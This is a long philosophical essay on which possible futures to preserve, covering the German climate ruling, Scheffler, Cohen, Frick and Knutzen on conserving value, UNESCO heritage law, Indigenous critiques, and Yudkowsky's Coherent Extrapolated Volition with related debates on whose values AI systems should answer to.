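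The court protected later Germans' freedom without telling them what to do with it or saying that some ways of living are better than others. It didn't compare a holiday flight with a visit to a dying parent. It even left them some room to disagree about nature, saying that future generations "who wish to carry on preserving these foundations" should not have to practise "radical abstinence" to do so.

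But the court did treat some uses of freedom differently from others. It held that activities which harm the climate will count for less and less against the duty to protect it as warming gets worse. This ranks activities by their emissions rather than their worth, so a flight for a pilgrimage comes to count for less just as a flight for shopping does. Once the carbon budget is gone, though, an activity that causes emissions may continue only if the rights behind it outweigh that duty, so somebody will have to decide whether the pilgrimage matters more than the shopping. The court could protect freedom over time without ranking its uses by worth largely because it left that judgement to later legislatures and courts.

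The court observed that setting a limit on warming also requires a value judgement, which no scientific finding can settle. It accepted the legislature's goal, taken from the Paris Agreement, of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. Elected representatives therefore set the standard, and the court examined whether they had shared the burdens of meeting it fairly over time. This division of work is sensible in a democracy, but those representatives are not accountable to anyone born after 2050.

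The court held that unborn people do not yet have fundamental rights. The state has a duty to protect future generations, but no individual can sue on their behalf. The environmental associations, which had presented themselves as advocates of nature, also lacked standing. The living claimants won because they expected to face the restrictions themselves after 2030. Someone aged ten in 2021 will be 89 in 2100, so claims like theirs can protect people many decades ahead, but they can protect people living in 2300 only if those people's interests happen to match those of today's children.

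The claimants from Bangladesh and Nepal could not use the argument about freedom because any later restrictions would apply in Germany. The court enforced what philosophers call an agent-relative duty, which Germany owes to people under its own laws. The court thought Germany might conceivably also have a duty to protect people abroad from climate change, but left the question open because it found that Germany would not have violated such a duty.

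In January 2022 the same German court refused to hear complaints by young people who wanted to apply this reasoning to individual German states, because the law had given those states no emissions budgets of their own that they could use up too quickly. South Korea's Constitutional Court adopted part of the reasoning in August 2024, in a case whose claimants included one who was still in the womb when the children's complaint began. It held that the country's climate law was unconstitutional because the law set no numerical targets for 2031 to 2049. The court relied mainly on the state's duty to protect people, but it shared the German court's concern about pushing the burden into the future.

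The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland in April 2024 and also stressed that future generations should not bear a disproportionate burden. Its approach to standing was almost the opposite of the German court's. It rejected the claims of four individual women but allowed an association of older Swiss women (average age 73) to sue, partly because people who cannot take part in today's decisions may have no other way of being heard.

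## Preserving what a community already values

The German court protected people's freedom without asking what they would use it for. People who love a particular place usually also want that place preserved. Suppose community A wants to build a reservoir in community B's valley and offers B another valley in exchange. The new valley has deeper soil, older trees and a finer church. B should accept under a standard that scores valleys by their qualities. Most of B's members would refuse, even knowing the soil is better, because they want the valley where they grew up. Only their history with it sets it apart from a better one, so a standard that leaves them out gives no reason to preserve it.

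This is the strongest reason to think a preservation criterion has to be relative to someone. Another reason is the number of valuable things. People speak about seven thousand languages, and anyone can agree that each has its beauties, but hardly anyone will work to keep more than one or two alive. A woman in B can decide which songs to teach her daughter from her own attachments, but not from a list of everything valuable.

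The case shows only that some reasons for keeping things refer back to the people who have those reasons. Other reasons may hold for everyone. Four philosophers who have defended keeping what already exists or is under way differ on this point.

### Attachments we already have

Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, argues that some of our strongest reasons to care about the future come from our existing attachments and our disposition to sustain the things we value. He grants that it also matters how much good we could do for future people, which is the focus of much philosophy about the future.

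Scheffler describes four kinds of reason to care about humanity's survival, which Greaves sets out in a review of his book. Reasons of love come from caring about humanity itself, much as we care about a person. Reasons of valuation come from caring about things that would end with humanity, such as graceful dancing and family celebrations. Reasons of interest come from the fact that many of our activities depend on people surviving us for their value. A philosopher, for example, doesn't want to be "a solipsistic scribbler labouring at a private diary". Scheffler thinks we also have reasons of reciprocity, because our lives gain value from later people, who in turn depend on us.

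In lectures at Oxford in 2015, Scheffler explained why he considers this outlook conservative in a non-political sense. Most of us believe many things are valuable without valuing them ourselves. A man whose family has owned an antique rug for generations has reasons to look after it that don't apply to equally fine rugs in other people's houses. This kind of attachment requires acquaintance, so nobody can be attached to an unwritten novel. Scheffler concludes that anyone who values anything will have some bias towards what exists, and he sees nothing irrational in that. The bias leaves room for making new things, and he adds that sustaining old ones can take a lot of imagination.

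On this view, anyone who loves something human has a reason to avoid extinction (F5). The choice among the other futures depends on who is choosing. B's attachments favour a small stable population on Earth (F2), while a woman in A who has devoted her life to spaceflight has the same kind of reason to keep expansion into space (F1) open.

Greaves objects that much of this describes what people care about without showing that they should care about it. Someone who wonders why she should worry about future generations may also wonder why she should love humanity, or value singing she will never hear. Greaves suggests that future people matter in their own right, and that decent people care about them because they recognise this. Scheffler means his reasons to justify our concern, and he could reply that Greaves's account leaves out the rug. The welfare of later people gives A and B the same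 reason to protect them, but it doesn't explain why B, unlike A, has a reason to teach B's songs.

Greaves is right, though, that attachment can't justify everything by itself. The would-be ruler who was a problem for Kreps's formula might be attached to the permanent authority in F4. Scheffler treats the belief that a thing is valuable as part of valuing it. That belief can be false, so the ruler could be wrong about F4, but somebody still has to judge whether F4 is worth valuing.

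### Refusing a better replacement

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. He described two ways of valuing a thing for more than the value in it. A person may value it because of its special relation to her, as the man values his rug, or as the particular valuable thing it is. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the collection that includes the essay, calls these personal value and particular value, and notes that Cohen was mostly concerned with particular value. A tourist with no tie to B's valley could regret its flooding because of the valley's particular value.

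Bader states the bias as a condition. If x is the value of the existing thing, y the value of its replacement and Δ(x) the extra weight that x gets for existing, we should replace the thing only if

y − x > Δ(x)

Suppose B's valley is worth 10 and gets an extra 3. B should then refuse a valley worth 12 but accept one worth 14. Cohen admitted that "conservatives sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value".

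Cohen's bias covers future things too, provided they will exist whatever we choose. Few future things meet that condition when the choice is between whole futures, so the bias favours futures that keep the valuable things we have now. It doesn't favour the cities of F1 or the festivals that people in F2 will hold in five centuries, because both depend on the choice.

Bader doubts that extra value can explain why we shouldn't replace things. Suppose B can choose between the valleys worth 12 and 14, and takes the one worth 12 by mistake. If having this valley adds 3 to its value, it is now worth 15, so B should refuse to exchange it for the one worth 14, even though B was wrong to choose it.

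Bader also asks whether, if we should cherish existing good things as Cohen argues, we should be equally eager to get rid of existing bad ones. A slum worth −10 would then count as −13, and replacing it with a slum worth −12 would seem like an improvement. Once built, the new slum would count as −15, so we should replace it with one worth −14. Each replacement would seem like an improvement but leave people worse off. Cohen could say that the bias applies only to good things, but Bader thinks he would need to explain why.

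Bader finds it more promising to say that existing things have a status we must respect than to assign them extra value. Like one of Ross's duties, this status could protect the valley without any claim that the valley makes the world better. But people would still have to decide which things have the status, a question Holland also faced about natural things.

Others have tried to keep Cohen's examples and drop his bias. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that a consequentialist can treat historical significance as something that makes an object valuable for its own sake. An exact copy of B's church would then be worth less than the original, because B's grandparents didn't marry in it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, relies on psychology instead. People become attached to the things in their lives, even fairly ordinary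 ones, and breaking those attachments hurts. This gives us a reason to favour an object that somebody is attached to over one that nobody is attached to.

The pain would give A a reason to spare the valley, since anyone has reason not to cause pain. But that reason would weaken if A waited until everyone who remembered the valley had died. Historical significance doesn't fade in the same way, though somebody has to judge which history is significant.

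### Humanity as something to conserve

Johann Frick applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole in 2017. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, explains Frick's view that humanity is valuable for its own sake, like natural wonders, great works of art and cultures, and that people who respond properly to that value will be disposed to make sure humanity survives. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, groups Frick with Cohen because both want to conserve something that exists, and contrasts them with philosophers who want to increase the number of flourishing lives.

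Frick's reason applies to everyone, including people who don't much like humanity. It is a reason against F5 but does little to help us choose among the other four futures, since all of them contain people. But Frick adds that humanity should survive in a flourishing state, so he could object to a future in which it only "grimly soldiers on".

What has to survive is also unclear. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, observes that people seldom use the word to mean just all living humans. They seem to mean something more like a corporation, which exists independently of its members. Frick leaves open what counts as the survival of humanity. If the settlers in F1 redesigned their bodies and forgot the Earth, A might say that humanity had survived and B that it had died out.

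Fanciullo argues that any value humanity has beyond the welfare of its members will conflict with that welfare. To simplify his example, suppose that if humanity continues, a thousand more people will live, and each life will be either barely worth living (scored 1) or barely not worth living (scored −1). Extinction scores 0. If all thousand lives are worth living, it is better for humanity to continue. If none is, Fanciullo expects that even Frick would prefer extinction. So if we turn good lives into bad ones, one at a time, the verdict must change at some point from continuing to extinction.

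Someone who counts only welfare can say when survival becomes worse than extinction. If each good life counts as +1 and each bad life as −1, 500 of each total 0, which is as good as extinction, and one more bad life makes survival worse. Someone who thinks humanity has extra value beyond welfare will prefer the even split to extinction. With 499 good lives and 501 bad ones, the total is −2. If that is no better than extinction, humanity's extra value is at most 2, the difference between one slightly good life and one slightly bad one, which is very little for something philosophers call a final value. If it is better than extinction, the verdict must change at some lower number of good lives, and Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose between 498 and 300.

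Frick's defenders could reply that outcomes near the middle are too different from extinction to rank precisely. We might likewise decline to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, and still decline if Einstein had written one more good paper. Fanciullo thinks this reply doesn't solve the problem, since the defenders would still have to say where the imprecision ends and extinction becomes clearly better.

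He accepts that this doesn't refute Frick. Humanity may have some definite extra value that nobody knows how to measure, but he thinks our inability to measure it should make us suspicious. The same suspicion would apply to many other values. Anyone who cares about both justice and prosperity, for example, will have trouble saying exactly how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. The welfare view avoids this trouble by counting only one kind of value, but B would think that gives up too much for a precise answer. Still, a community that wants humanity to survive should be able to say roughly how bad life could get before it changed its mind, and Frick's view doesn't help it do so.

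Fanciullo directs the same argument at Scheffler, who also thinks humanity has a value independent of our attachments to it. He sets aside the reasons that come from attachment.

### Projects humanity hasn't finished

In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) thinks an account based on preservation leaves something out. If people wanted only to keep what they value, each generation might as well hope for a culture that never changed. But many people feel, when they think about extinction, that the story can't be over yet. Knutzen explains this feeling by the goals of collective projects. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, so people can get closer to completing it. He assumes that art has no such goal, so we can want people to continue it but not to finish it. He calls the value of keeping an activity going "perpetuation-value", and the value of getting closer to a worthwhile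 goal "progress-value".

Knutzen compares scientists in different centuries to runners in a long relay race. One runner crosses the finish line, but the whole team wins, and someone who can't run may still want the team to finish. On his view, further progress in science doesn't depend on any particular person contributing to it or finding it meaningful. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett expressed a similar hope for the human story in 1978 but treated it as a personal preference, while Knutzen is looking for reasons that other people should accept too.

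One of the paper's reviewers asked whose business is unfinished. For much of history, only privileged people from a few cultures could do science, and they sometimes pursued it at the expense of other people's projects. Knutzen answers that "humanity's business" stands for all human projects of the right kind, and that leaving a project incomplete can be bad even if some people never shared it. He considers conflicts between worthwhile projects a question of justice, which he leaves open.

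That is a reasonable way to explain why extinction would be bad, but choosing among futures that contain people is harder. The search for life on other planets is a reason to prefer F1, but B may not want to join that search. If the people who list the projects all admire space probes, they are open to the criticism that Cremer and Kemp made of existential risk research, that its values are parochial.

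In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that humanity's future can be meaningful in the way a single life can. He uses the philosopher Susan Wolf's account, on which a life gets its meaning from active engagement in projects of worth. But he thinks Knutzen draws the wrong conclusions. Wolf counts making art and improving people's lives among these projects, and neither has an end point. Artists will still have art to make after builders finish the Sagrada Família in Barcelona. So humanity would still have reasons of this kind to survive after it had completed science.

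Masny also denies that a project has to be under way. In his view, someone who drifts through life has a reason to find something worth doing. If humanity had never tried to understand or create anything, it would likewise have a reason to begin, and therefore to survive. Knutzen says his own reasons would not apply in that case. The two also disagree about time. Knutzen thinks his view gives history an importance it lacks if we count only welfare. Masny imagines billions of people completing science in fifty years, and the same number doing equivalent work over five thousand years. Other things being equal, he finds the two futures equally meaningful.

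Knutzen could keep his conclusions by giving up the comparison with individual lives, though Masny points out that he would then need new arguments for the value of a meaningful future. Or he could accept a longer list of projects, since he already presents unfinished business as only one of several reasons against extinction. B would prefer the longer list, because its festivals have no goal that anyone could complete and so have no progress-value. On Wolf's account the festivals can still count if they are projects of worth, but whether they are is a judgement about value on which A and B may disagree.

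### Reasons for one community or for everyone

These arguments can sound alike because each is a case for protecting something that already exists. They differ in who has the reason to protect it.

| Argument | What people should keep | Who has the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scheffler, attachments | What someone already values | The person or community attached to it |
| Cohen, personal value | A thing with a special relation to someone | That person |
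| Cohen, particular value | An existing valuable thing | Everyone |
| Frick | Humanity | Everyone |
| Knutzen | Progress on worthwhile shared projects | Everyone |

A reason to preserve something is agent-relative, meaning that it is a reason for particular people rather than for everyone, only when it rests on attachment or personal value. The case for a criterion for what to preserve that is relative to particular people therefore succeeds for only part of what people want to preserve. If B is attached to a valley that A could destroy, that attachment gives A a reason to spare the valley only if everyone should respect what other people cherish.

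The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the human species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually favour extinction, so our descendants may face a tragic choice between these two kinds of reason.

Amartya Sen suggested in the early 1980s that the value of an outcome itself can depend on the evaluator's position. He later compared this to eyesight. The sun and the moon look about the same size from the Earth, and although that is true only from here, it isn't a matter of opinion, because anyone standing here would see the same thing. Similarly, a father who has neglected his child might be right to judge the result worse than a stranger should, because he caused it. F2 could then be the best future from the position of people whose home is the valley, and A could agree that this is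 how things look from there, though both communities could still be mistaken about it.

In *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'* (2007), Mark Schroeder doubts that "good relative to B" has a clear meaning. In ordinary English, "good for B" means that something benefits B, and "good from B's point of view" usually means that B thinks it is good. Sen needs a third meaning, because B might be right to keep the valley at some cost to its own welfare, and B might also be wrong about what is good. Some defenders of the idea call an outcome good relative to B if B ought to prefer it. But then telling B to keep F2 because it is best relative to B comes close to telling B to keep F2 because B ought to prefer it.

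Schroeder's doubt is a serious problem for anyone who wants a separate ranking of outcomes for each community. B can avoid the problem by saying only that it has a reason to keep F2 that A lacks, which is enough for Scheffler's argument.

### Who puts heritage on the list?

International law contains standards of both kinds. In 1972 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the World Heritage Convention. It covers monuments, buildings, and natural and cultural sites of "outstanding universal value". The guidelines for applying it define this as significance "so exceptional as to transcend national boundaries", so a site is supposed to qualify because it matters to everyone.

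States still decide what goes on the list. Each government nominates sites on its own territory, expert bodies assess them, and a committee of 21 states decides. Article 11 requires "the consent of the State concerned" but does not mention the consent of the people who live there. In the 1970s Kenya evicted the Endorois, a community of herders, from land around Lake Bogoria to make a game reserve. In 2010 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights published its decision that the eviction violated the community's rights. The committee listed the lake as part of a larger site in 2011, and the Commission objected that nobody had obtained the Endorois' free, prior and informed consent.

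The early rules for judging whether a site was authentic gave a lot of weight to its original materials. This suited stone buildings better than wooden ones such as Japan's old temples, which carpenters keep standing by replacing decayed timbers. In November 1994, 45 experts met in Nara, Japan, and agreed on the Nara Document on Authenticity, which rejects "fixed criteria" for judging value and authenticity. They wrote that people must judge heritage "within the cultural contexts to which they belong", and that responsibility for it belongs first "to the cultural community that has generated it". The document changed what experts look for, but it is not a treaty, and states kept control of nominations.

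UNESCO's 2003 Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage gives communities a larger role. It covers the practices, knowledge and skills that communities, groups and sometimes individuals "recognize as part of their cultural heritage". Nobody has to show that a practice matters to all humanity. But governments submit the nominations for the convention's international lists, with the community's participation and consent, and a committee of 24 states chooses among them.

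The 2003 convention also covers only heritage that is "compatible with existing international human rights instruments" and with mutual respect among communities and sustainable development. Even if B sincerely regarded a ritual that injures children as part of its heritage, the convention would not cover it. The community's standard is therefore subject to a general one that B did not write and that applies whether or not B agrees with it.

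The carnival in the Belgian town of Aalst tested that limit. The committee had listed it in 2010, partly for its tradition of mockery. In March 2019 one float carried giant caricatures of Orthodox Jews with hooked noses and bags of money. Jewish organisations and UNESCO condemned it, while the mayor defended the carnival's freedom to make fun of everyone. Shortly before the committee met that December, the mayor announced that the town would give up its place on the list. The committee removed the carnival anyway, citing repeated racist and antisemitic displays. It had never before removed a practice for such a reason. The committee could use a general standard to decide what UNESCO would honour, but it could not make the town follow that standard, and the carnival went ahead in February 2020, again with caricatures of Jews.

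Even an undisputed listing protects one thing, not a whole future. Putting B's valley on the World Heritage List would favour the futures in which the valley survives, but there might be several of those. The settlers in F1 could leave it as a park for visitors from other planets, and the authority in F4 could turn it into a museum. In F5, the old church might stand for centuries after extinction. A festival needs people to hold it, so listing the festival would at least count against F5. Neither listing would secure the small, stable population that makes F2 attractive to B.

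### Peoples whose world has already ended

In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte criticises people who worry about the future for often treating disaster as something yet to happen. He discusses stories about climate change in which ecosystems collapse, people have to leave their homes and whole cultures disappear. Many Indigenous peoples have already lived through these things under colonial rule, and Whyte suggests that their ancestors might have seen our present as a dystopia. Stories that place the disaster entirely in the future leave out these peoples and what they have learned from surviving it.

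Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury, in *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'* (2020), criticise writing about human extinction and global catastrophe on similar grounds. They put "the" in quotation marks because they think authors who warn about the end of the world often mean one world, built largely by white Western societies, and treat it as everybody's. Colonisation and slavery destroyed other worlds. Mitchell and Chaudhury turn to Black and Indigenous writers who imagine futures in which their own peoples flourish. Some of these futures would require the present order to end.

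Extinction would kill the descendants of colonised peoples along with everyone else, so the criticism applies mainly when people go beyond preventing extinction and decide which kinds of society to save.

Cohen's bias towards existing things favours whatever has survived, which is awkward because most of it may belong to people who destroyed someone else's villages. Suppose B took its valley four generations ago from another community, D, whose great-grandchildren now live in a distant city and are learning their language from recordings. B's attachment to the valley is real, and Cohen would count the valley among the things to keep. He can't ask anyone to keep D's villages, because they no longer exist. Scheffler can do more for D, since people may remain attached to what they have lost. D's attachments give it a reason to keep open the futures in which its people return, and B's love of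 the valley does not cancel that reason. But the table of five futures has no column for D, so a pass mark applied to the scores of A, B and C would leave D out.

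## Extrapolating what people would want

Community B scores a small, stable population on Earth (F2) at 9, but some of the beliefs behind that score may be false. Its members might think that nobody could keep a festival going on another planet, or that community D left the valley willingly. If learning the truth would change their score, today's score seems a poor guide to what they should preserve. One proposal is therefore to use the scores people would give if they knew more and had thought longer.

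We already correct wishes in this way in everyday cases. Loeb (1995) imagines wanting to see a man hanged, then learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, uses "volition" for what Fred would want if he knew where the diamond was. He proposed that a future superintelligent AI should work out humankind's volition and act on it wherever people's volitions agree.

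### From billions of people to one answer

The procedure starts with everyone alive when the system is built. The system models each person's mind in enough detail to estimate how their wishes would change if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together" with other people. Yudkowsky describes the result as an estimate of what the person would think after learning more, reflecting for a year and maturing for fifty years.

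People might lose some of their wishes if they were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says this is because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky also imagines people growing up together, because people form their views in company and he doesn't want to know what each would decide alone.

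Some of these estimates deserve more trust than others. Yudkowsky calls a volition "spread" if nobody can predict where it would end up, and "muddled" if it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana but complain if she didn't get one. He uses "distance" for how hard the volition would be to explain to the person today, ranging from one she would agree with as soon as she heard the explanation to one she would find incomprehensible.

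Volitions cohere when many of them agree strongly, with little muddle or spread, and no strong disagreement counters them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, so this isn't a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to require less agreement to prevent a narrow range of outcomes than to steer people into one. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. He thought that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a fair reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

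Where volitions diverge, the system should leave the options open and wait for people to decide. The proposal's preservation criterion is therefore to keep the futures that well-informed people would still disagree about. If the estimates are too chaotic to use, the system must stop rather than guess. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent.

He meant all this only as a starting point, which people's volition could replace with a different procedure or a constitution. Within two days he had moved his rules about agreement out of the core of the proposal, because a bad procedure would be hard to replace if every change needed broad agreement. He saw that if 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He refused to prevent this with a bill of rights because he expected to get at least three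 out of ten rights wrong. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the system off.

Yudkowsky wanted to avoid imposing his own morality, but he concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Somebody also has to decide how far to extrapolate and how much agreement is enough.

### Advice from a better-informed self

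Philosophers had already used idealised wishes to define what is good for one person. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes Peter Railton's 1986 definition. In it, A+ is a person, A, with full knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited imagination and faultless reasoning about means to ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were going to be in A's position.

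Railton asks what A+ would want for A because A+ may want different things for himself. For example, A+ has no use for an encyclopaedia, though A might learn a lot from one. If we defined A's good by what A+ wants for himself, we would wrongly conclude that A gains nothing from reading one. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to want to want it under ideal conditions, by which he meant imagining it as fully as possible. His definition depends on what "we" would want, so anyone who applies it must decide how many people that includes. Railton's definition needs only one person, but it covers only what is good for that person. For example, A+ could tell a woman in B whether she would be happier in the valley without telling her what she owes to D.

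Theories of this kind need a single fully informed standpoint from which to give advice. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable. To compare two lives properly, the adviser must know what each is like from the inside. *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of Sobel's argument, describes two ways she might find out. She could live the lives in turn and remember them all, but someone who remembers living on Mars can't experience the valley as a woman who has never left it does. Or she could forget each life before starting the next, but then her verdicts may contradict one another, and somebody needs a rule for combining them. According to Murphy (1999), Sobel thinks the limits that full information removes help to shape our capacity to value things at all. For example, a villager may love her valley partly because it is the only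 home she has known.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that the adviser would have any authority over us. Learning everything might change a person's motives so much that the adviser would be, in effect, someone else. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals about who to become are already among her motives, so an adviser who starts from those motives can take her ideals into account.

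The outline of Sobel's argument replies that he expects too much in assuming the adviser must never make a mistake, since people following any moral theory sometimes make mistakes. One commenter imagines two people who each live for a day. Alice spends hers reading a good book, and Bob spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. We can surely say whose life is better. That doesn't show that an adviser could compare every pair of lives, but choosing which futures to preserve may not require this.

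I find an objection by David Enoch harder to answer. We have a reason to put fresh batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be correct and we would have no reason to improve it. If B's informed wishes are good evidence of which futures are worth preserving, then something other than those wishes makes the futures worth preserving, and a theory of value tries to describe it. If instead the informed wishes themselves make a future valuable for B, we need some reason to prefer them to the wishes B has now. Carlsmith calls this second view idealising subjectivism in *On the limits of idealized values*.

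Fred's case gives only a limited reason to extrapolate what people want. He already wants the diamond, so correcting his mistake about the boxes helps him get it. But a woman who would stop loving the valley after ten years of philosophy may not have made a mistake about how to get what she wants. *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) notes that some philosophers think an account of welfare doesn't need idealised wishes at all.

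### Which argument comes first

Even someone who accepts the authority of her informed self may have more than one such self. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, a forum post, describes ideal conditions for reflection, with a comfortable house by a lake, an AI adviser fluent in every school of philosophy, and simulations in which copies of your younger self read the same authors in a different order. The copies might end up with different values. This could happen because people grow more attached to their principles each time their views settle into a consistent whole, which gives an advantage to the principles they meet early.

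Somebody has to choose other conditions besides the order. Years alone in the house could make you lonely, but any companions would influence you. With the outside world on pause, you might never feel the urgency that leads people to devote themselves to a cause. The post calls a person's values "under-defined" if nothing about her beliefs and psychology singles out one set as hers. It also quotes Carlsmith's conclusion that you can choose to treat the verdicts of hypothetical selves as authoritative, but they can't settle for you what to value. These arguments are about imagined reflection, and nobody has tested them by experiment.

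In the five-futures example, suppose half of B's members are open to persuasion. They will all learn how well people could live in space and how much suffering large populations have caused. They come to share A's scores if they learn about space first, and C's scores if they learn about suffering first. The other half of B keeps its present scores. The table uses the pass mark of 5.

| What the open-minded half learns first | Futures that all of B keeps | Futures that half of B keeps | B's list if half is enough | B's list if it takes more than half |
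|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (B today) | F2, F3 | none | F2, F3 | F2, F3 |
| Space | F3 | F1, F2 | F1, F2, F3 | F3 |
| Suffering | F2, F3 | F5 | F2, F3, F5 | F2, F3 |

Whoever plans the lessons can therefore put either expansion into space (F1) or extinction (F5) on B's list without telling anyone anything false. The list also depends on how B combines its members' views. If B averages their scores, F1 gets 6 when they learn about space first and 2.5 when they learn about suffering first, and F5 isn't on the list in either order.

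Yudkowsky would probably treat this as spread and keep open whatever passes in either order. If half of B is enough, this keeps F1, F2, F3 and F5. The approach is cautious and seems fair to both halves of B, but it gives very little guidance because it excludes only the permanent authority (F4).

### Who goes into the extrapolation

Yudkowsky argues for including everyone alive by asking what he would advise if al-Qaeda's programmers were building a superintelligence and honestly feared getting it wrong. Neither side could persuade the other to include only its own group, whether Muslims or people like Yudkowsky. Each would therefore advise the other to include the whole world, and Yudkowsky follows that advice himself.

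This is a good argument for treating rival human groups alike, but a weaker one for giving chimpanzees the same treatment, because they will never build such a system or advise anyone who does. Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated majority decide later whether to give chimpanzees citizenship. He included infants in the collective procedure partly because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, so a procedure that followed each individual's own volition might never turn infants into adults.

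A majority vote cannot settle who is entitled to vote in it, which political theorists call the boundary problem. Suppose groups A, B and C have 30 members each and vote on whether to admit group D, which has 20. All of A and 10 members of C are in favour, and everyone else is against, so D loses by 50 to 40. If D's members could also vote, all in favour, D would win by 60 to 50. Each result is correct for its own electorate, so choosing the right electorate requires a judgement made outside the vote.

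In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin examined the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it. The principle is circular if it covers only the people the decision will actually affect, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and what they decide depends on who votes. Goodin concluded that the defensible version includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which he thought would be almost everyone everywhere.

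A choice among whole futures also affects animals and people not yet born. The wishes of future people depend partly on the choice, and C would want to include every animal that can suffer. Artificial minds are harder to count, because whoever can copy one could add a thousand voters with the same opinion. The choice can't affect how the lives of the dead go, but if the system models what people would want under conditions they never meet, it isn't obvious that it should model only the living. B might want its ancestors included, and D could then ask to include its own ancestors, whom B's ancestors drove out.

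### Whose values should an AI system answer to?

LaCroix (2026) considers a similar question about AI systems already in use in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He argues that a system is only ever aligned relative to some principal, the economists' term for a person on whose behalf someone else acts. A system that serves the company that built it may work against the people it affects. The more principals we include, the fewer specific preferences they all share, and he thinks humanity as a whole shares almost none. Values abstract enough for everyone to accept, such as justice, are too vague to determine what a machine should do. He concludes that deciding whose values count is a task for institutions and not just for engineers.

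LaCroix supports this with conceptual argument and existing examples rather than new data. One example is software that predicts crime from arrest records, which sends police back to neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. He also suggests that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people, though he says this is not a theorem. His point about shared preferences is partly logical, since adding people can never enlarge the set of things they all want. But the set need not become empty, and A, B and C all keep F3. LaCroix is also discussing people's current preferences, whereas Yudkowsky expected knowledge to bring people closer together, because many disputes rest on factual mistakes. Neither measures how much agreement would remain.

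Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling suggested in 2025 that people who disagree about values might still agree on a fair process for deciding what a system should do. LaCroix grants that this could reduce conflict over authority, but replies that people with more power and information would still have more influence over the process, and that a fair process would not make a machine's workings visible. The proposal also leaves open which people have to accept the process.

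*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) is about the categories designers use when they ask for people's views. Mushkani uses "ontological flattening" to mean turning a contested, local meaning into a fixed category that people treat as neutral and can hardly challenge. He wants affected people to have standing to contest and revise the categories as well as a system's outputs.

Mushkani's evidence consists of 11 expert interviews, which he reports only in aggregate, and three urban projects described in companion papers. In one project, participants proposed 634 concepts for judging public spaces, and workshops reduced these to six criteria. The researchers then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and used majority voting to turn them into preferences for training an image generator, although many of the answers were neutral. In another project, 12 people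 labelled 100 street scenes. On some questions they disagreed more than chance would predict, so there was no stable answer to judge a model against. Mushkani presents the projects as illustrations and hasn't tested whether his proposed audit improves anything.

The argument applies to F2 on our list, which combines a future in which B keeps the valley with one in which D's people return to it. Even if we scored F2 using a perfect model of every member of A, B and C, we would not learn the answer to the question D cares about most.

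Extrapolation also raises the issue of standing in a new way, because a system could act on someone's volition without asking them. Yudkowsky saw the danger when humans do this to one another. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to know Fred's real wishes. He thought a machine could go further because it might extrapolate more reliably and would lack our evolved tendency to meddle, but Fred would have to take both claims on trust.

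### Agreeing on what to avoid

Informed people may never agree on the best future, but they might agree on enough to rule out some bad ones, as Cremer and Kemp hoped most moral theories would. In the example, with a pass mark of 5, everyone still accepts F3 and rejects F4, whichever facts half of B learns first. Agreement about extinction (F5) is less stable because it depends on that order. If the three communities are the same size, two-thirds of all people reject F5 when that half of B learns about space first, but only one-half of all people do when it learns about suffering first.

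The agreement on F4 also depends on the pass mark. If the pass mark were 4, groups A and C and the persuaded half of B would keep F4, which is five-sixths of everyone in either order. People who share an informed view of life under a permanent authority can still disagree about whether it is bad enough to exclude.

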